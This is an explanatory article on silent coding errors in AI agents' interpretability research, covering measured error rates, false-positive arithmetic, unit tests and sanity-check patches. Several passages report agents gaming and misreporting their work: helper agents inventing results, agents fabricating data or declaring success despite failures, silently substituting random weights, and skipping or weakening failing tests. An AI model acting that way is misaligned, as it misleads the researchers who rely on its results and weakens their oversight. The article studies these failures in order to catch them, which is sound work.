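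Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described 8 of the 10 components correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best task descriptions on the benchmark, got 1 right and 7 wrong, often because it described a signal that only correlated with the answer as a cause of it.

### Grading whole projects

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, graded agents' experiments directly. Their system, also called Mechanist, gives its agents a library of 32 interpretability methods with working code and notes on common failures, and runs a brief sanity check before each full experiment. They compared it with Claude Code and with AI Scientist, an earlier system for automated research. Each system received the main claims of 16 recent interpretability papers, without the papers or their code, and had to test them by designing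 and running its own experiments. Three human experts and two language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored every attempt.

The human experts gave Mechanist 87.2% for its use of data, 83.3% for experimental design, 92.2% for execution and 86.5% for analysis. These scores were roughly 9% to 13% higher than Claude Code's and 31% to 38% higher than AI Scientist's. The language models' scores also put Mechanist first, but with smaller gaps, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the human experts were more sensitive to subtle errors of method.

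For the 92.2% execution score, the judges considered whether a system had used the specified data and models and whether its written conclusions matched its recorded numbers, so the score doesn't mean that 92.2% of the code was correct. An experiment that patches the wrong token can satisfy both conditions, since its conclusion will match whatever number the faulty code printed. Wang and colleagues give no count of bugs, but they describe two choices Claude Code made in an experiment on steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations) that would raise no error. It used a different steering method from the one required, and it fixed the strength of the intervention without trying other values.

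The *Mechanist* paper contains a discrepancy that a reader can't resolve without the code. In one case study, the system trained a "student" model on harmless answers written by an unsafe "teacher", and the student became less safe. The standard version of this experiment starts the teacher and the student from the same base model. The main text lists Qwen3.5-9B for both, but the appendix lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the teacher. This may be only a writing error.

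Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied two projects in much greater depth. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, and asked authors from the original papers to grade the results. One question was about the structure and control of language models' personas, and the other was about how to detect shifts in the data given to a tabular model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own model use, and a separate compute budget.

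The agents did all the engineering, which included running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. The only technical fault they couldn't fix was a bug in the software that ran the agents. The graders still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and objected to the choice of data and the reasoning. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal would. A bug such as a hook that changes nothing could lead an agent to the same kind of conclusion.

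Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and all their committed code, looking for hidden or misrepresented results, and found no significant cases in the final papers. They did find five cases where a helper agent had invented or misreported a result. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check its helpers, caught all five. That kind of check works when a report disagrees with the code's output, but not after a silent error, because the report then matches output that is itself wrong.

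### Silent errors in other kinds of code

The nearest thing to a measured rate comes from official statistics. Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs to answer 30 questions from European data, such as the gap between female and male unemployment. Every question had a known answer. The model attempted each one three times under four conditions:

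| What the model received | Programs that ran | Silent errors among those |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the name of the dataset | 71 of 90 | 64.8% |
| Also a guide to the dataset's codes and units | 69 of 90 | 33.3% |
| The guide, and up to three attempts with error messages | 90 of 90 | 23.3% |
| The guide, and up to three attempts without error messages | 87 of 90 | 20.7% |

The guide roughly halved the silent errors but barely changed the number of programs that ran, so the crash rate would have been a poor way to estimate the silent error rate. The model got 69 of 90 answers exactly right both with and without error messages, which suggests the gain came from having more attempts.

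Necula counts more than wrong numbers as silent errors. In the third condition, 15 of the 21 silent errors were in the answer's form or unit, and 6 were in the selection of data or the values. Faults in the grading can also inflate a silent error rate. In an earlier run, Necula hadn't told the model exactly what format the grader required, and the measured accuracy in that condition was 23.4 points too low.

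These rates don't apply directly to interpretability. A patching experiment usually has more steps than a statistical query, and the agent has no published answer to compare with. But Necula ran the model with extended reasoning off, and an agent that can reason and inspect its data might do better.

Results from ordinary software development suggest that agents seldom catch such errors later. *FeatureArc* (2026) had coding agents extend the same program over several stages and checked each stage with hidden tests. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agents did not notice the earlier error. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. They usually stopped work once their own tests passed, although passing those tests was a poor predictor of passing the hidden ones.

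Agents may also change an experiment to get it running. *Beyond Execution* (2026) warns that when data or computing power runs short, an agent may use a smaller dataset or even random weights without reporting it. A model with random weights would still pass a check that patching the last layer at the final token gives E = 1.

Reviews of finished papers give a rough idea of how often errors survive into them. In *FARS* (2026), human reviewers compared the output of a fully automated research system with the underlying code, logs and raw results. They described at least one integrity failure in 44.0% of 282 reviews, and recorded a formal violation in 16.7%. The failures include poor experimental design and references that don't exist, so only some of them are coding errors. People make coding errors too, and a mass replication found them in about a quarter of the recent papers it checked from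 leading economics and political science journals.

Newer models still have this problem, as far as anyone has tested them. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, examined 800 research projects by agents in seven scientific fields, using eight combinations of model and software that included Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. They sorted the failures into 45 patterns, which recurred across all eight combinations. They mainly conclude that agents don't habitually check what they have produced against what they found. Another agent did most of the labelling, although it agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 projects.

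*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), a study of decision-making in a game and a conveyor simulator, used agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 models. The researchers tested every analysis script on cases with known outcomes before using it on the results, and found that a statistic on agreement between decisions wrongly included decisions made without ammunition. Such errors therefore still occur with more recent models, but we can't tell from one project how often.

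### Why a pleasing result escapes debugging

Goodfire found that its research agents were "biased toward optimism". They tended to read bugs as breakthroughs, which Goodfire calls "eureka"-ing. For example, an agent would make a mistake that produced 100% accuracy and accept the figure at face value. A badly named cache file could produce that score by causing a probe to be tested on its own training data. Agents also described weak results as meaningful, and sometimes made up data when a bug stopped them from getting real results.

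*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports similar behaviour from four attempts at automated research. The agents declared success despite obvious failures, and the one paper that was published had to be edited to tone down its claims. Both accounts come from people who worked closely with agents, and neither measures how often this happened. They also concern older models, and Goodfire expected much of the behaviour to fade as models improved.

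An agent that debugs only when a result contradicts its hypothesis can end up with too many false effects, even if it has no tendency to exaggerate. It fixes bugs that hide the effects it expects but leaves in bugs that create them. Suppose it expects a patch to restore the answer and gets E = 0. It looks for a mistake, finds that the hook never returned the edited tensor, and fixes it. If a padding error gives E = 0.6 instead, the result matches the hypothesis, so the agent moves on without finding the error.

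The best evidence for this asymmetry comes from an experiment on people. In *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) tested 1,036 applicants for research positions at the World Bank. The applicants read about six trials of a teaching method, all with positive results, and most predicted a similar effect in a new trial. They then received data from an invented trial, with documentation explaining that the number 99 stood for a missing test score. Anyone who treated the 99s as real scores got a clear effect, although the correct answer was close to zero.

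Ferman and Finamor randomly varied whether the mistake in the first analysis made the teaching method look helpful, as applicants expected, or harmful. Applicants were almost 20% more likely to notice the mistake when it gave the unexpected result. They all had the same documentation and the same mistake to find, so the difference came from the direction of the result.

*Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes experimenters who search for bugs while their result disagrees with accepted theory and stop once it agrees. Because physicists usually expect to find nothing new, this habit works against new discoveries. The same habit favours false discoveries in interpretability, where the expected result is usually an effect.

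Nobody seems to have repeated Ferman and Finamor's experiment with agents. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) comes close. It gave agents identical data to analyse and found that their conclusions strongly followed their prior beliefs. This finding concerns how agents interpret results in general, and doesn't directly show that they debug unwelcome results more carefully.

The agents in the two projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied, however, weren't optimistic. They began with ambitious positive claims but dropped them when early tests failed, and a later run with GPT-5.6 Sol also ended in a negative finding. If anything, the agents accepted null results too easily, after small tests that could have missed a real effect. Yet one episode fits the pattern of selective checking. After the agent working on tables had settled on a negative conclusion, a test on a second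 model seemed to reverse it, so the agent checked the statistics and found an error. By then the positive result was the surprising one, and the agent might not have noticed an error that supported its negative conclusion.

### How many positive results would be right?

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how false effects affect the reliability of agents' findings. Suppose agents test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 20% are true. Suppose also that a sound experiment detects a true effect 80% of the time (its power) and reports an effect that isn't there 5% of the time (its false-positive rate).

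Without bugs, the agents detect 160 of the 200 true effects and report 40 false ones among the other 800 hypotheses. So 160 of their 200 positive results, or 80%, are correct.

Now suppose that 10% of the experiments contain a bug that always produces an effect:

| Positive results | Hypothesis true | Hypothesis false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 900 sound experiments | 144 | 36 | 180 |
| From 100 faulty experiments | 20 | 80 | 100 |
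| All | 164 | 116 | 280 |

Of the 280 positive results, 164 (about 59%) are now correct. Twenty of those are correct only by luck, because the faulty code would have reported an effect whether or not there was one.

In general, let π be the share of hypotheses that are true, w the power, α the false-positive rate and b the share of experiments with a bug that always yields an effect. The probability that a positive result is right is then

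$$P = \frac{(1-b)\,\pi w + b\,\pi}{(1-b)\,[\pi w + (1-\pi)\alpha] + b}$$

With the other numbers unchanged, P is about 68% when b is 5% and about 47% when b is 20%. Necula's silent error rates can't simply replace b, because many silent errors hide an effect or only change its size.

Bugs can do this much damage because they produce false positives far more often than chance does. At the usual 5% significance threshold, a sound test of a false hypothesis gives a positive result one time in twenty, while the faulty code gives one every time. A stricter threshold won't help if the false effect is large and has little noise.

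Retrying after a null result makes positive results less reliable. Suppose an agent that gets a null result writes new code and tries again on new prompts, up to three attempts in total, and stops at the first positive result. Each new program again has a 10% chance of containing the bug. For a false hypothesis, the chance of a positive result is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.145 in one attempt and about 0.37 in three. For a true hypothesis, the chance in three attempts is about 0.99. A positive result is then right only about 40% of the time. Without the bugs, it would be right 63% of the time after the same three attempts, so retrying and bugs both contribute to the false positives.

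HyVE also stops its rounds of hypothesis and validation at the first positive result. It is instructed to treat an ambiguous result as a refutation, which protects against weak evidence. But if a bug produces a large, clean effect, HyVE accepts the result and ends the search.

### Why running the same code again doesn't help

If an agent reruns the same code on the same prompts, it will normally get the same number, so the probability that a positive result is right stays at 59% in the example.

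Repeating the experiment on new prompts adds little evidence if the code may have a bug, because faulty code would report an effect on those prompts too. Without bugs, a second positive result would raise the probability that the effect is real from 80% to about 98%. With a 10% chance of the bug, the probability rises only from 59% to 62%. If a second programmer writes the experiment separately, with an independent 10% chance of the bug, and also finds an effect, it rises to about 89%.

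Ten positive results in a row can be a bad sign. A sound experiment with 80% power has about a 90% chance of missing a true effect at least once in ten runs, while the faulty code always gives a positive result. If the same code gives a positive result on ten separate sets of prompts, the probability that the hypothesis is true falls to about 33%. Ten positive results would be much less suspicious if the effect were larger and the power close to 100%.

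Rerunning the code from real projects can miss these errors too. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined code that agents had written for their own research papers. In 33 repositories, rerunning the code gave the published numbers, but in 8 of those the code didn't match the claims in the paper.

A second attempt by the same agent is a less independent check than it seems. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found that coding agents often submitted confident but wrong fixes to software, and repeated the same wrong fix across separate runs. An agent that misreads the definition of an induction score may well misread it the same way when it writes new code, and the two programs will agree.

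## Which errors can unit tests and library checks catch?

A unit test runs a small piece of code on an input whose correct output is known and raises an error if the code's output differs. It can turn a silent error into a crash that the agent will notice. Tests of only a line or two can catch many of the mistakes described so far.

### Testing the experiment's own code

For a patching experiment, the most useful test is probably one that turns the chosen position back into text:

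```python
def check_position(tokens, pos, countries):
    for row, country in zip(tokens, countries, strict=True):
        assert tokenizer.decode(row[pos]) == country

check_position(clean_tokens, 4, [" France"])
check_position(corrupted_tokens, 4, [" Germany"])
```

If the agent forgot the start token and wrote 3 instead of 4, the test decodes " of" instead of " France" and the program stops. The test has to use the array that goes into the model, after any padding, because tokenizing the prompt again may give different positions. *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, the documentation of TransformerLens' current model class, lists `generate` among the functions that accept the start-token setting, but its entry for `generate` describes the setting as having no effect. An agent can't tell from this whether " France" is at index 3 or 4 during generation, but it can decode the tokens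 to check.

The same class has a function, `get_token_position`, that finds a token's index and raises an error if the token is absent. By default it returns the first match. In a prompt such as "Germany is in Europe. The capital of Germany is", the agent might want the second mention of Germany but get the first. Decoding the token at that index wouldn't expose the mistake if both mentions have the same token.

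A test for equal prompt lengths should count only non-padding tokens. Padding gives every row of a batch the same length, so a test that compares array shapes would always pass.

A counter inside the hook should record one call per pass through the model, so generating ten tokens gives ten calls. Two calls in a single pass suggest a duplicate hook. A count of zero can mean that the code called a module's `forward` method directly, which silently ignores hooks, as TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.components* notes. A hook that edits a copy but doesn't return it still counts as one call, so catching that error requires a test that the edit changes the output.

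To find leftover hooks, the agent can count them before and after each experiment:

```python
sum(len(m._forward_hooks) for m in model.modules())
```

Comparing the two hook counts is safer than requiring zero hooks, because some libraries attach their own. It is also safer than relying on TransformerLens' `reset_hooks`, which by default doesn't remove hooks that the user added as permanent.

### What a shape can't show

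Asserting shapes catches the broadcasting error. Code can also name the axes, as TransformerLens does with annotations such as `'batch pos d_model'`. A program that checks these annotations during a run can stop when the same axis has different sizes in two arrays. Because it compares only sizes, a transposed table of twelve prompts by twelve layers still passes. Testing with three prompts would expose the error.

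Many wrong activations have the right shape, so a shape test can't detect them, and the hook's name may not identify them either. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` twice, once as the attention module's output and once as the residual stream after attention. Both vectors have the same shape, but a test can distinguish them by checking a sum. In GPT-2 Small, the residual stream entering a layer, plus the attention output and the MLP output, must equal the stream leaving it, apart from rounding.

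Placeholder data can also pass a shape check. When a weight matrix doesn't exist, TransformerLens' `get_params` function returns zeros of the appropriate shape so that code written for other models keeps running. An agent that analysed those zeros might report that the component contributes nothing. The *Unit Test Design Guidelines* for Ludwig, a library that builds neural networks, describe tests of shape and type as "minimal assurance" that a function works.

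### A metric with a hand-computed answer

Metric functions are easy to test because they don't need a model. This test makes up the logits for two prompts:

```python
def test_metric():
    logits = torch.zeros(2, 3, 5)    # 2 prompts, 3 tokens, 5 vocabulary entries
    logits[0, -1, 1] = 3.0           # entry 1 stands for "Paris"
    logits[1, -1, 2] = 1.0           # entry 2 stands for "Berlin"
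```

    diff = logit_difference(logits, right=1, wrong=2)
    assert diff.tolist() == [3.0, -1.0]

    e = normalised_effect(patched=0.0, clean=3.0, corrupted=-1.0)
    assert e == 0.25
```

The first assertion fails if the function subtracts in the wrong order, reads the first token instead of the last, or returns a column instead of a plain list. The three axes have different sizes, so code that mixes them up is more likely to crash. The second assertion uses a patched score of 0.0 because the test would still pass at 1.0 if the code swapped the clean and corrupted scores. With 0.0, the swap gives 0.75 and the test fails.

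The test still passes if the real experiment pads its prompts on the right and reads the answer from a padding token. Catching this bug requires another made-up test case in which the last position is padding.

### Checks that run when a model loads

An agent's tests usually take for granted that the library underneath works. nnterp, the library that Dumas built on top of NNsight, gives the modules of different Hugging Face models the same names. nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* describes the tests that it runs each time it loads a model:

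- It has found the modules and renamed them correctly.
- Each layer's output has the expected shape, with axes for prompt, token and vector.
- If the user has asked for attention probabilities, they have the right shape, they sum to 1 for each token, and changing them changes the model's output.

According to Dumas, this validation caught Hugging Face's switch from tuples to bare tensors on the first day. The last test in the list matters because an array of attention probabilities can look correct even when it is a copy that the model never uses.

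nnterp also lists two things that it can't guarantee. The model might transform the attention probabilities again between the hook and the point where it uses them. In that case an edit would still change the output, so the test would pass, but the model would be using different numbers from the ones the agent wrote. And the renaming may cause some models to behave differently from the Hugging Face original in rare cases. Dumas calls the tests sanity checks and accepts that subtle bugs may remain in how the library identifies modules. nnterp skips some tests if the user delays loading the weights, and it warns users whose versions of NNsight or Hugging Face's library it hasn't been tested with.

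All these tests check the library. If an agent patches " of" instead of " France", nnterp will still load the model, pass every test and return the wrong result.

### Reimplementing a model or wrapping it

nnterp runs Hugging Face's own code for each model, whereas TransformerLens originally rewrote every model in one common form. Researchers could then write an experiment once and run it on any supported model, with hooks at points that the original code doesn't expose. But someone had to rewrite each new design by hand, and Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, describes any difference from the Hugging Face version as "a latent source of bugs". An experiment on a faulty copy can be coded perfectly and still give results about a network that nobody else uses.

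Version 3.0 of TransformerLens, released in April 2026, reversed this approach with a new class, TransformerBridge. It keeps the Hugging Face model and attaches hooks through an adapter, a file that maps one family of models onto TransformerLens' names. The old class still works but is due to be removed.

TransformerLens only partly wraps Hugging Face's models. Researchers often want attention scores before the softmax, the step that turns them into weights that sum to one, but Hugging Face's attention module returns only the weights. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.position_embeddings_attention module* therefore reimplements attention step by step for Llama, Gemma, Qwen and other models that use rotary position embeddings. Rotary embeddings encode a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its query and key vectors.

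That reimplementation has had bugs too. The developers' notes on a large TransformerLens update, which list Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as co-author, describe several. In one, the attention code for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 paired numbers the way Llama does, instead of pairing neighbouring numbers as ERNIE does. Both pairings produce arrays of the same shape, but the logits differed from Hugging Face's by up to 13.6. By comparison, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs in the Paris/Berlin example is 4.0.

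Another bug kept TransformerLens' wrappers in training mode, which left dropout on. Dropout sets random activations to zero during training and should be off afterwards. Any model with a nonzero dropout rate could therefore give different outputs for the same prompt, and a patch that did nothing would then seem to have a small effect. The developers found the bug while adding a model whose small test version had a dropout rate of 10%.

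Wrapping also changed the activations that users get by default. The old class rearranged a model's weights when loading them, which preserved the model's predictions but changed its internal activations. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the new class leaves the weights unchanged unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. The old class moved the constant part of each head's output, its value bias, into a single term for the whole layer. Setting a GPT-2 head's output to zero therefore removes that constant in the new class but not in the old one. An agent that copies an ablation from an older tutorial can get a different effect size, even though both versions of the model make the same predictions when nothing is ablated.

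A wrapper also inherits faults from the model code it wraps. In *Bug Report*, the user atbolsh describes a Gemma 4 model in Hugging Face's library that produced wrong logits when a particular prompt had exactly seven padding tokens on the left, though slightly more or less padding caused no problem. A test that compares a wrapper with Hugging Face's model would pass because both would contain the same fault.

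### Comparing one engine with another

Comparing separately written programs can expose errors that a wrapper shares with the program it wraps. On 31 August 2026, the interpretability platform Neuronpedia released interp-engine, which runs models through vLLM, a program for fast text generation. Lin (2026), in *Introducing*, reports that Neuronpedia compared interp-engine's outputs for more than 50 models with those of other interpretability engines and Hugging Face's library. Neuronpedia found "multiple incorrect outputs" in other engines and helped fix them.

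Lin doesn't name the engines or give the number of errors, so readers can't use the announcement to judge how reliable any particular library is. It does show that published tools were returning wrong numbers, which no test of an agent's own code would have revealed. Neuronpedia has published the comparison scripts and plans to rerun them periodically. Lin expects agents to use the engine and hopes it will "just work" once its name is added to a prompt.

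Two correct implementations of the same computation rarely give identical numbers, so a comparison needs a tolerance, and choosing one is difficult. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones a token goes through. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a typical error of about 0.002 in the logits of one such model, Mixtral, in 16-bit precision. One bug in the developers' notes, a setting that the code read but never applied, caused a difference of about 0.005 in one component. These figures measure different things, but a tolerance of 0.01 would have hidden the bug, and one of 0.001 might reject correct code. TransformerLens' *AGENTS.md*, the project's rules for AI coding agents, forbids them from dismissing a difference as rounding without evidence.

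A library can also list a model as supported when nobody has checked its outputs. TransformerLens supports more than 9,000 models, but its *transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.verify_models module* shows that by default a verification run takes at most ten unverified models from each family, starting with the most downloaded. The function `check_model_support` reports support and verification separately, so an agent can check both before starting an experiment.

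### When the test repeats the mistake

Library developers can check their code against the original model's output. An agent writing a new metric often has only its own reading of the definition to check against, so if that reading is wrong, the tests will be wrong in the same way, as happened with the off-by-one induction score.

Writing the tests from the paper before writing the code helps with a different problem. It stops the agent from running the code, copying the number it prints into an assertion and calling that a test. It doesn't correct a misreading, because the agent reads the same definition either way. A test based on what the metric is for has a better chance. An induction head should attend to an earlier copy of the token that comes next, so for a repeated sequence of distinct tokens the agent could write:

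```python
assert tokens[key(q)] == tokens[q + 1]
```

Here `key(q)` is the position that the score checks when the head attends from position `q`. The faulty key fails the test because it points to an earlier copy of the current token. The test contains no formula from the paper, so misreading the formula can't affect it, but the agent still has to understand what an induction head does.

According to TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide*, developers should take notes on the original source, including the line where it defines each module, before they write an adapter. An agent could likewise quote the paper's definition next to each test, so a reviewer can compare the two without searching the paper.

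Tests by a second author offer more protection if that author works from the paper and doesn't see the code. Suppose 100 agent-written metric functions each rest on a misreading of a paper. Tests based on the same misreading catch none of these errors. If a second author independently misreads the paper the same way 10% of the time, that author's tests catch 90. If the second author is another copy of the same model and repeats the first agent's misreading half the time, the tests catch 50.

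The second author's mistakes also cause false alarms. If errors are independent, about 90 of the 900 correct functions would fail because their tests are wrong. These would make up half of all failures, and an agent that always changes the code until the tests pass would break those 90 functions. When code and test disagree, someone has to check both against the definition.

A regression test checks that a known bug hasn't returned. After fixing the dropout bug, TransformerLens' developers added a test that the model gives the same output twice. Such a test only catches a mistake someone has already made, but it takes little effort and its purpose is clear. The project's rules require agents to reproduce a bug in a test before they fix it, which proves that the test can fail. The adapter guide warns against tests that can't fail because they set up a fake object to return a value and then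 check that it returns that value.

An agent can apply the same idea to bugs it hasn't had by shifting the position by one, swapping the two caches or leaving out a hook's return statement, then checking whether any test fails. The TransformerLens developers did something similar with the FalconMamba model. They hid one setting from their code, and the difference from the reference calculation rose from about 0.0000002 to more than 0.001, which showed that the test depended on that setting. This method shows which coding mistakes the tests would catch, but it can't detect a misreading that the code and the tests share.

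An agent under pressure to finish may also weaken the tests. TransformerLens forbids agents from skipping a failing test to get a passing result, inventing test counts, or claiming that tests passed without running them. Its reviewers also rerun the tests. Someone reviewing an agent's experiment should also check whether the agent changed a test after it failed.

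## Which sanity-check interventions show that the code does what it says?

Unit tests check one piece of code at a time, so they can miss errors in how the pieces work together. For example, one function may store activations correctly and another may write them correctly, but the two may number the layers differently. A sanity-check intervention runs the whole experiment with a patch whose result follows from the network's structure, so the agent knows the correct result in advance, whatever the model has learned.

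The six checks below should all call the experiment's own patching function, because a copy written for testing might work when the original doesn't. In the code, `patched` is that function, `corrupted_acts` and `clean_acts` are stored activations, and `same` stops the program if two sets of logits differ by more than a chosen tolerance. The prompts have a start token, so "is" has index 5.

```python
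every = slice(None)
base, target = model(corrupted), model(clean)
assert not torch.equal(base[:, -1], target[:, -1])         # the prompt must matter

same(patched(corrupted, corrupted_acts, 8, every), base)   # self-patch
same(patched(corrupted, clean_acts, 8, every), target)     # full patch

late = patched(corrupted, clean_acts, 8, slice(5, None))   # patch "is" only
same(late[:, :5], base[:, :5])                             # later positions
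```

The `assert` line is needed because a broken model can pass every check after it. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, loaded OLMo-3 through code that left an attention weight unfilled. The last token's activations were then identical for different prompts. In such a model the clean and corrupted logits are the same, so a full patch passes even if the hook does nothing. They found the fault with a test that requires different prompts to give different activations. The fault was one of five bugs in software they had developed with an AI coding assistant, and one of two that would have produced a false conclusion.

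### Putting a run's own activations back

In a self-patch, the agent stores the activations from the corrupted run and patches them back into the same prompt. Each patched value equals the one it replaces, so the later layers compute the same logits as they would without the patch, and E must be 0.

The check fails if the code stores the residual stream after layer 7 but writes it after layer 8, which removes layer 8's contribution, or if it loads an old cache file from another prompt. The check should be run at the position the experiment uses as well as at every position, since the mistake may be in the indexing.

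Researchers already report this check. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied a model that chooses between labelled options and found that patching a layer with its own activations gave a difference of exactly 0.0. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), which patches information about survey respondents, also requires such a self-patch to have no effect. It runs the check only on the first three pairs of each type, so it could miss a fault that depends on a later prompt's length.

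*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) uses a weaker version of this check. Its code adds the difference between a source and a target conversation, and the control uses the same conversation for both, so the difference is zero. Adding zero changes nothing even at the wrong layer or token, so the control can't detect either mistake.

A hook that does nothing also passes the self-patch test. The faulty `rebind` hook edits a copy and never returns it, but the self-patched run still scores the expected -1.0.

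### Reproducing the other run

For a full patch, the agent replaces the residual stream at every position after one layer with the stream from the clean run. Let R be the residual stream at all positions after layer L, and let F stand for everything the model does after that layer. Then

$$\text{logits}_{\text{patched}} = F(R_{\text{clean}}) = \text{logits}_{\text{clean}}$$

The output must match the clean run at every position for every token in the vocabulary. With the `rebind` hook, the patched run still scores -1.0 when it should score 3.0, so E is 0 where the structure requires 1. Together, the two checks show that the hook does nothing.

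This is the same patch that gives E = 1 at every layer when an agent loops over the network. Correct code always produces that value, so the patch is a useful test of the code but not evidence about how the network works.

The derivation assumes that later layers receive information only through the residual stream. In models where they also read token embeddings or reuse keys and values from earlier layers, the patch has to replace those too.

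A hook on a component's output needs a different check, because patching one head or MLP may not reproduce the clean run. In the Paris/Berlin example, "is" has the same embedding in both prompts, so patching the output of every attention module and every MLP at that position rebuilds the clean residual stream there. The next-token logits must then match the clean run. If patching a single MLP reproduces the clean logits exactly, the hook is probably on the residual stream by mistake.

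Published work seems to use only special cases of the full patch. *Refit the Probe* (2026) patched a small Mamba model, which has no attention, at the position where the experiment read the answer. Patching the last layer recovered 100.0% of the gap in all four training runs, a result the paper calls trivial and treats as a test of the protocol. Patching one layer earlier recovered 97.5% on one task and 98.4% on another, and these are real measurements because the final layer could still have changed the result.

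*Encoded Early, Used Late* reads its results with a probe at the last layer, and patching that layer gave an average effect of 1.01. The paper takes this as evidence that the measurement is calibrated. But two patches with effects of 0.52 and 1.50 would also average 1.01, so the code should test each patch separately.

### Patches that can't reach backwards

Tokens in a causal transformer attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so patching one position must not change the output at any earlier position. In the code above, the patch replaces the residual stream at "is", so the logits from the start token through the country must stay the same.

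The check fails if the patch is applied at an earlier position than intended, or if the metric reads a later one. Suppose a script pads a short prompt on the right and reads the answer at index -1, which is a padding token. The agent patches the padding positions and measures the logit difference with the experiment's own metric. The result wouldn't change if the metric read "is", as it should, but it almost certainly changes because the metric reads a padding token. The full patch can't expose this mistake, because it reproduces the clean run at the padding token too.

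A check can also fail because of the model's own code. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, tested whether later tokens affect earlier positions, without any patching. They ran two sequences that differed only in the last token and compared every layer's output at all earlier positions. Eight public models showed a difference of exactly zero. But in Hugging Face's code for two others, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, information leaked from later blocks of text to earlier ones. The blocks are 256 and 128 tokens long, respectively, so a prompt shorter than one block can't reveal the leak.

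Kim and colleagues also planted 192 faults in the eight models. Their test identified the exact layer every time, while inspecting the attention masks found none of the faults. Three models from the Falcon-H1 family also looked clean at first, but the test didn't detect faults planted in them either. As loaded, these models gave identical outputs for different inputs. A check whose correct result is zero can always pass because nothing is working, so an agent needs at least one check whose correct result is a change.

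The later-positions check doesn't apply to models whose tokens attend in both directions, such as the one in *Deneb-Vritra*.

Similarly, if the agent patches the output of layer 8, the outputs of layers 0 to 7 must stay the same, because the model has already computed them. The post *attribution patching activation patching at industrial scale* describes this as part of the method, and an agent can check it by comparing every layer's output with and without the patch. The TransformerLens demo notebook has a related test, which stops a run after the first layer and asserts that the attention pattern there is identical to the one from a complete run.

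A change in an earlier layer can mean that the hook is in the wrong place or that an old hook is still attached. An in-place edit can also cause it, because the stream leaving layer 7 and the stream entering layer 8 may be the same tensor, in which case the edit changes both.

*THEIA* (2026), which studies a network built from separate logic modules, applies the same idea to a vector other than the one it patches. It reports that this second vector passed a byte-for-byte equality check for all 4,719 pairs.

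### Reading the patch back and scaling it

In the read-back check, a second hook records the activation after the patch. The patched position must hold the clean run's value, and every other position must hold the corrupted run's value. The second hook should read the input of the next layer, because a hook on the patched layer records the value from before the edit if the code attached it before the patching hook.

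Comparing the recorded value with the vector that the code wrote shows only that the code applied the edit. A better check compares it with the value that the same hook reads on a fresh run of the clean prompt, which also tests the cache. If the code stored the wrong layer or loaded an old file, the two values differ.

The last check scales the patch. Let h be the activation at the patched position and s the strength of the patch:

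$$h_s = (1 - s)\,h_{\text{corrupted}} + s\,h_{\text{clean}}$$

At patch strength s = 0, the output must match the unpatched run, and at s = 1 it must match an ordinary patch. Strengths in between have no such reference output. A strength of 0.5 needn't restore half the effect, since the later layers aren't linear.

Code often uses h + s(h_clean - h) instead. The two formulas are algebraically equivalent, but rounding can prevent this one from returning h_clean at s = 1. Suppose one coordinate is 256 in the corrupted run and about 1.3 in the clean run. In bfloat16, the difference of -254.7 rounds to -255, so the patch writes 1.0 instead of 1.3. The first formula gives the exact value at both s = 0 and s = 1.

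The order of the runs also matters. If the code multiplies the stored vector in place, a run at s = 0 turns it into zeros, and the next run, at s = 1, writes those zeros where the clean activation belongs. This exposes the error, because the output of the s = 1 run differs from that of an ordinary patch made beforehand. If the s = 1 run comes first, both runs give the expected result and the error goes unnoticed.

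Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, ran the steering hook at zero strength before steering an image-and-text model that judges earthquake damage, and the logits were bit-for-bit identical to the unsteered model's. But the hook returns the original tensor when the strength is zero, so the arithmetic of the edit never runs. The check therefore shows that attaching the hook doesn't change the logits, but not that the formula is right. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, also checks that patching nothing reproduces the unpatched probability exactly.

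The s = 0 run is also the best defence against a mismatched baseline, provided the agent compares it with the corrupted score used in the formula for E. Zavattari and colleagues ran a similar check when they tested edited models, and found that the unedited model didn't behave in the evaluation as it had during data collection. The program wasn't stopping at the end of the model's turn, so a reply such as "ACTION: d1" became "ACTION: d1user" and counted as wrong. This made the unedited model look worse than it was, and so made every edit look better. After the repair, the unedited model's rates in evaluation and data collection agreed to within 8 percentage points, which is close enough to expose a large fault but doesn't rule out a small one.

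### Conditions and tolerances

The patch must be the only difference between the runs for the predicted results to hold. The prompts must have the same length and padding, dropout must be off, and both runs must use the same precision, batch size and device.

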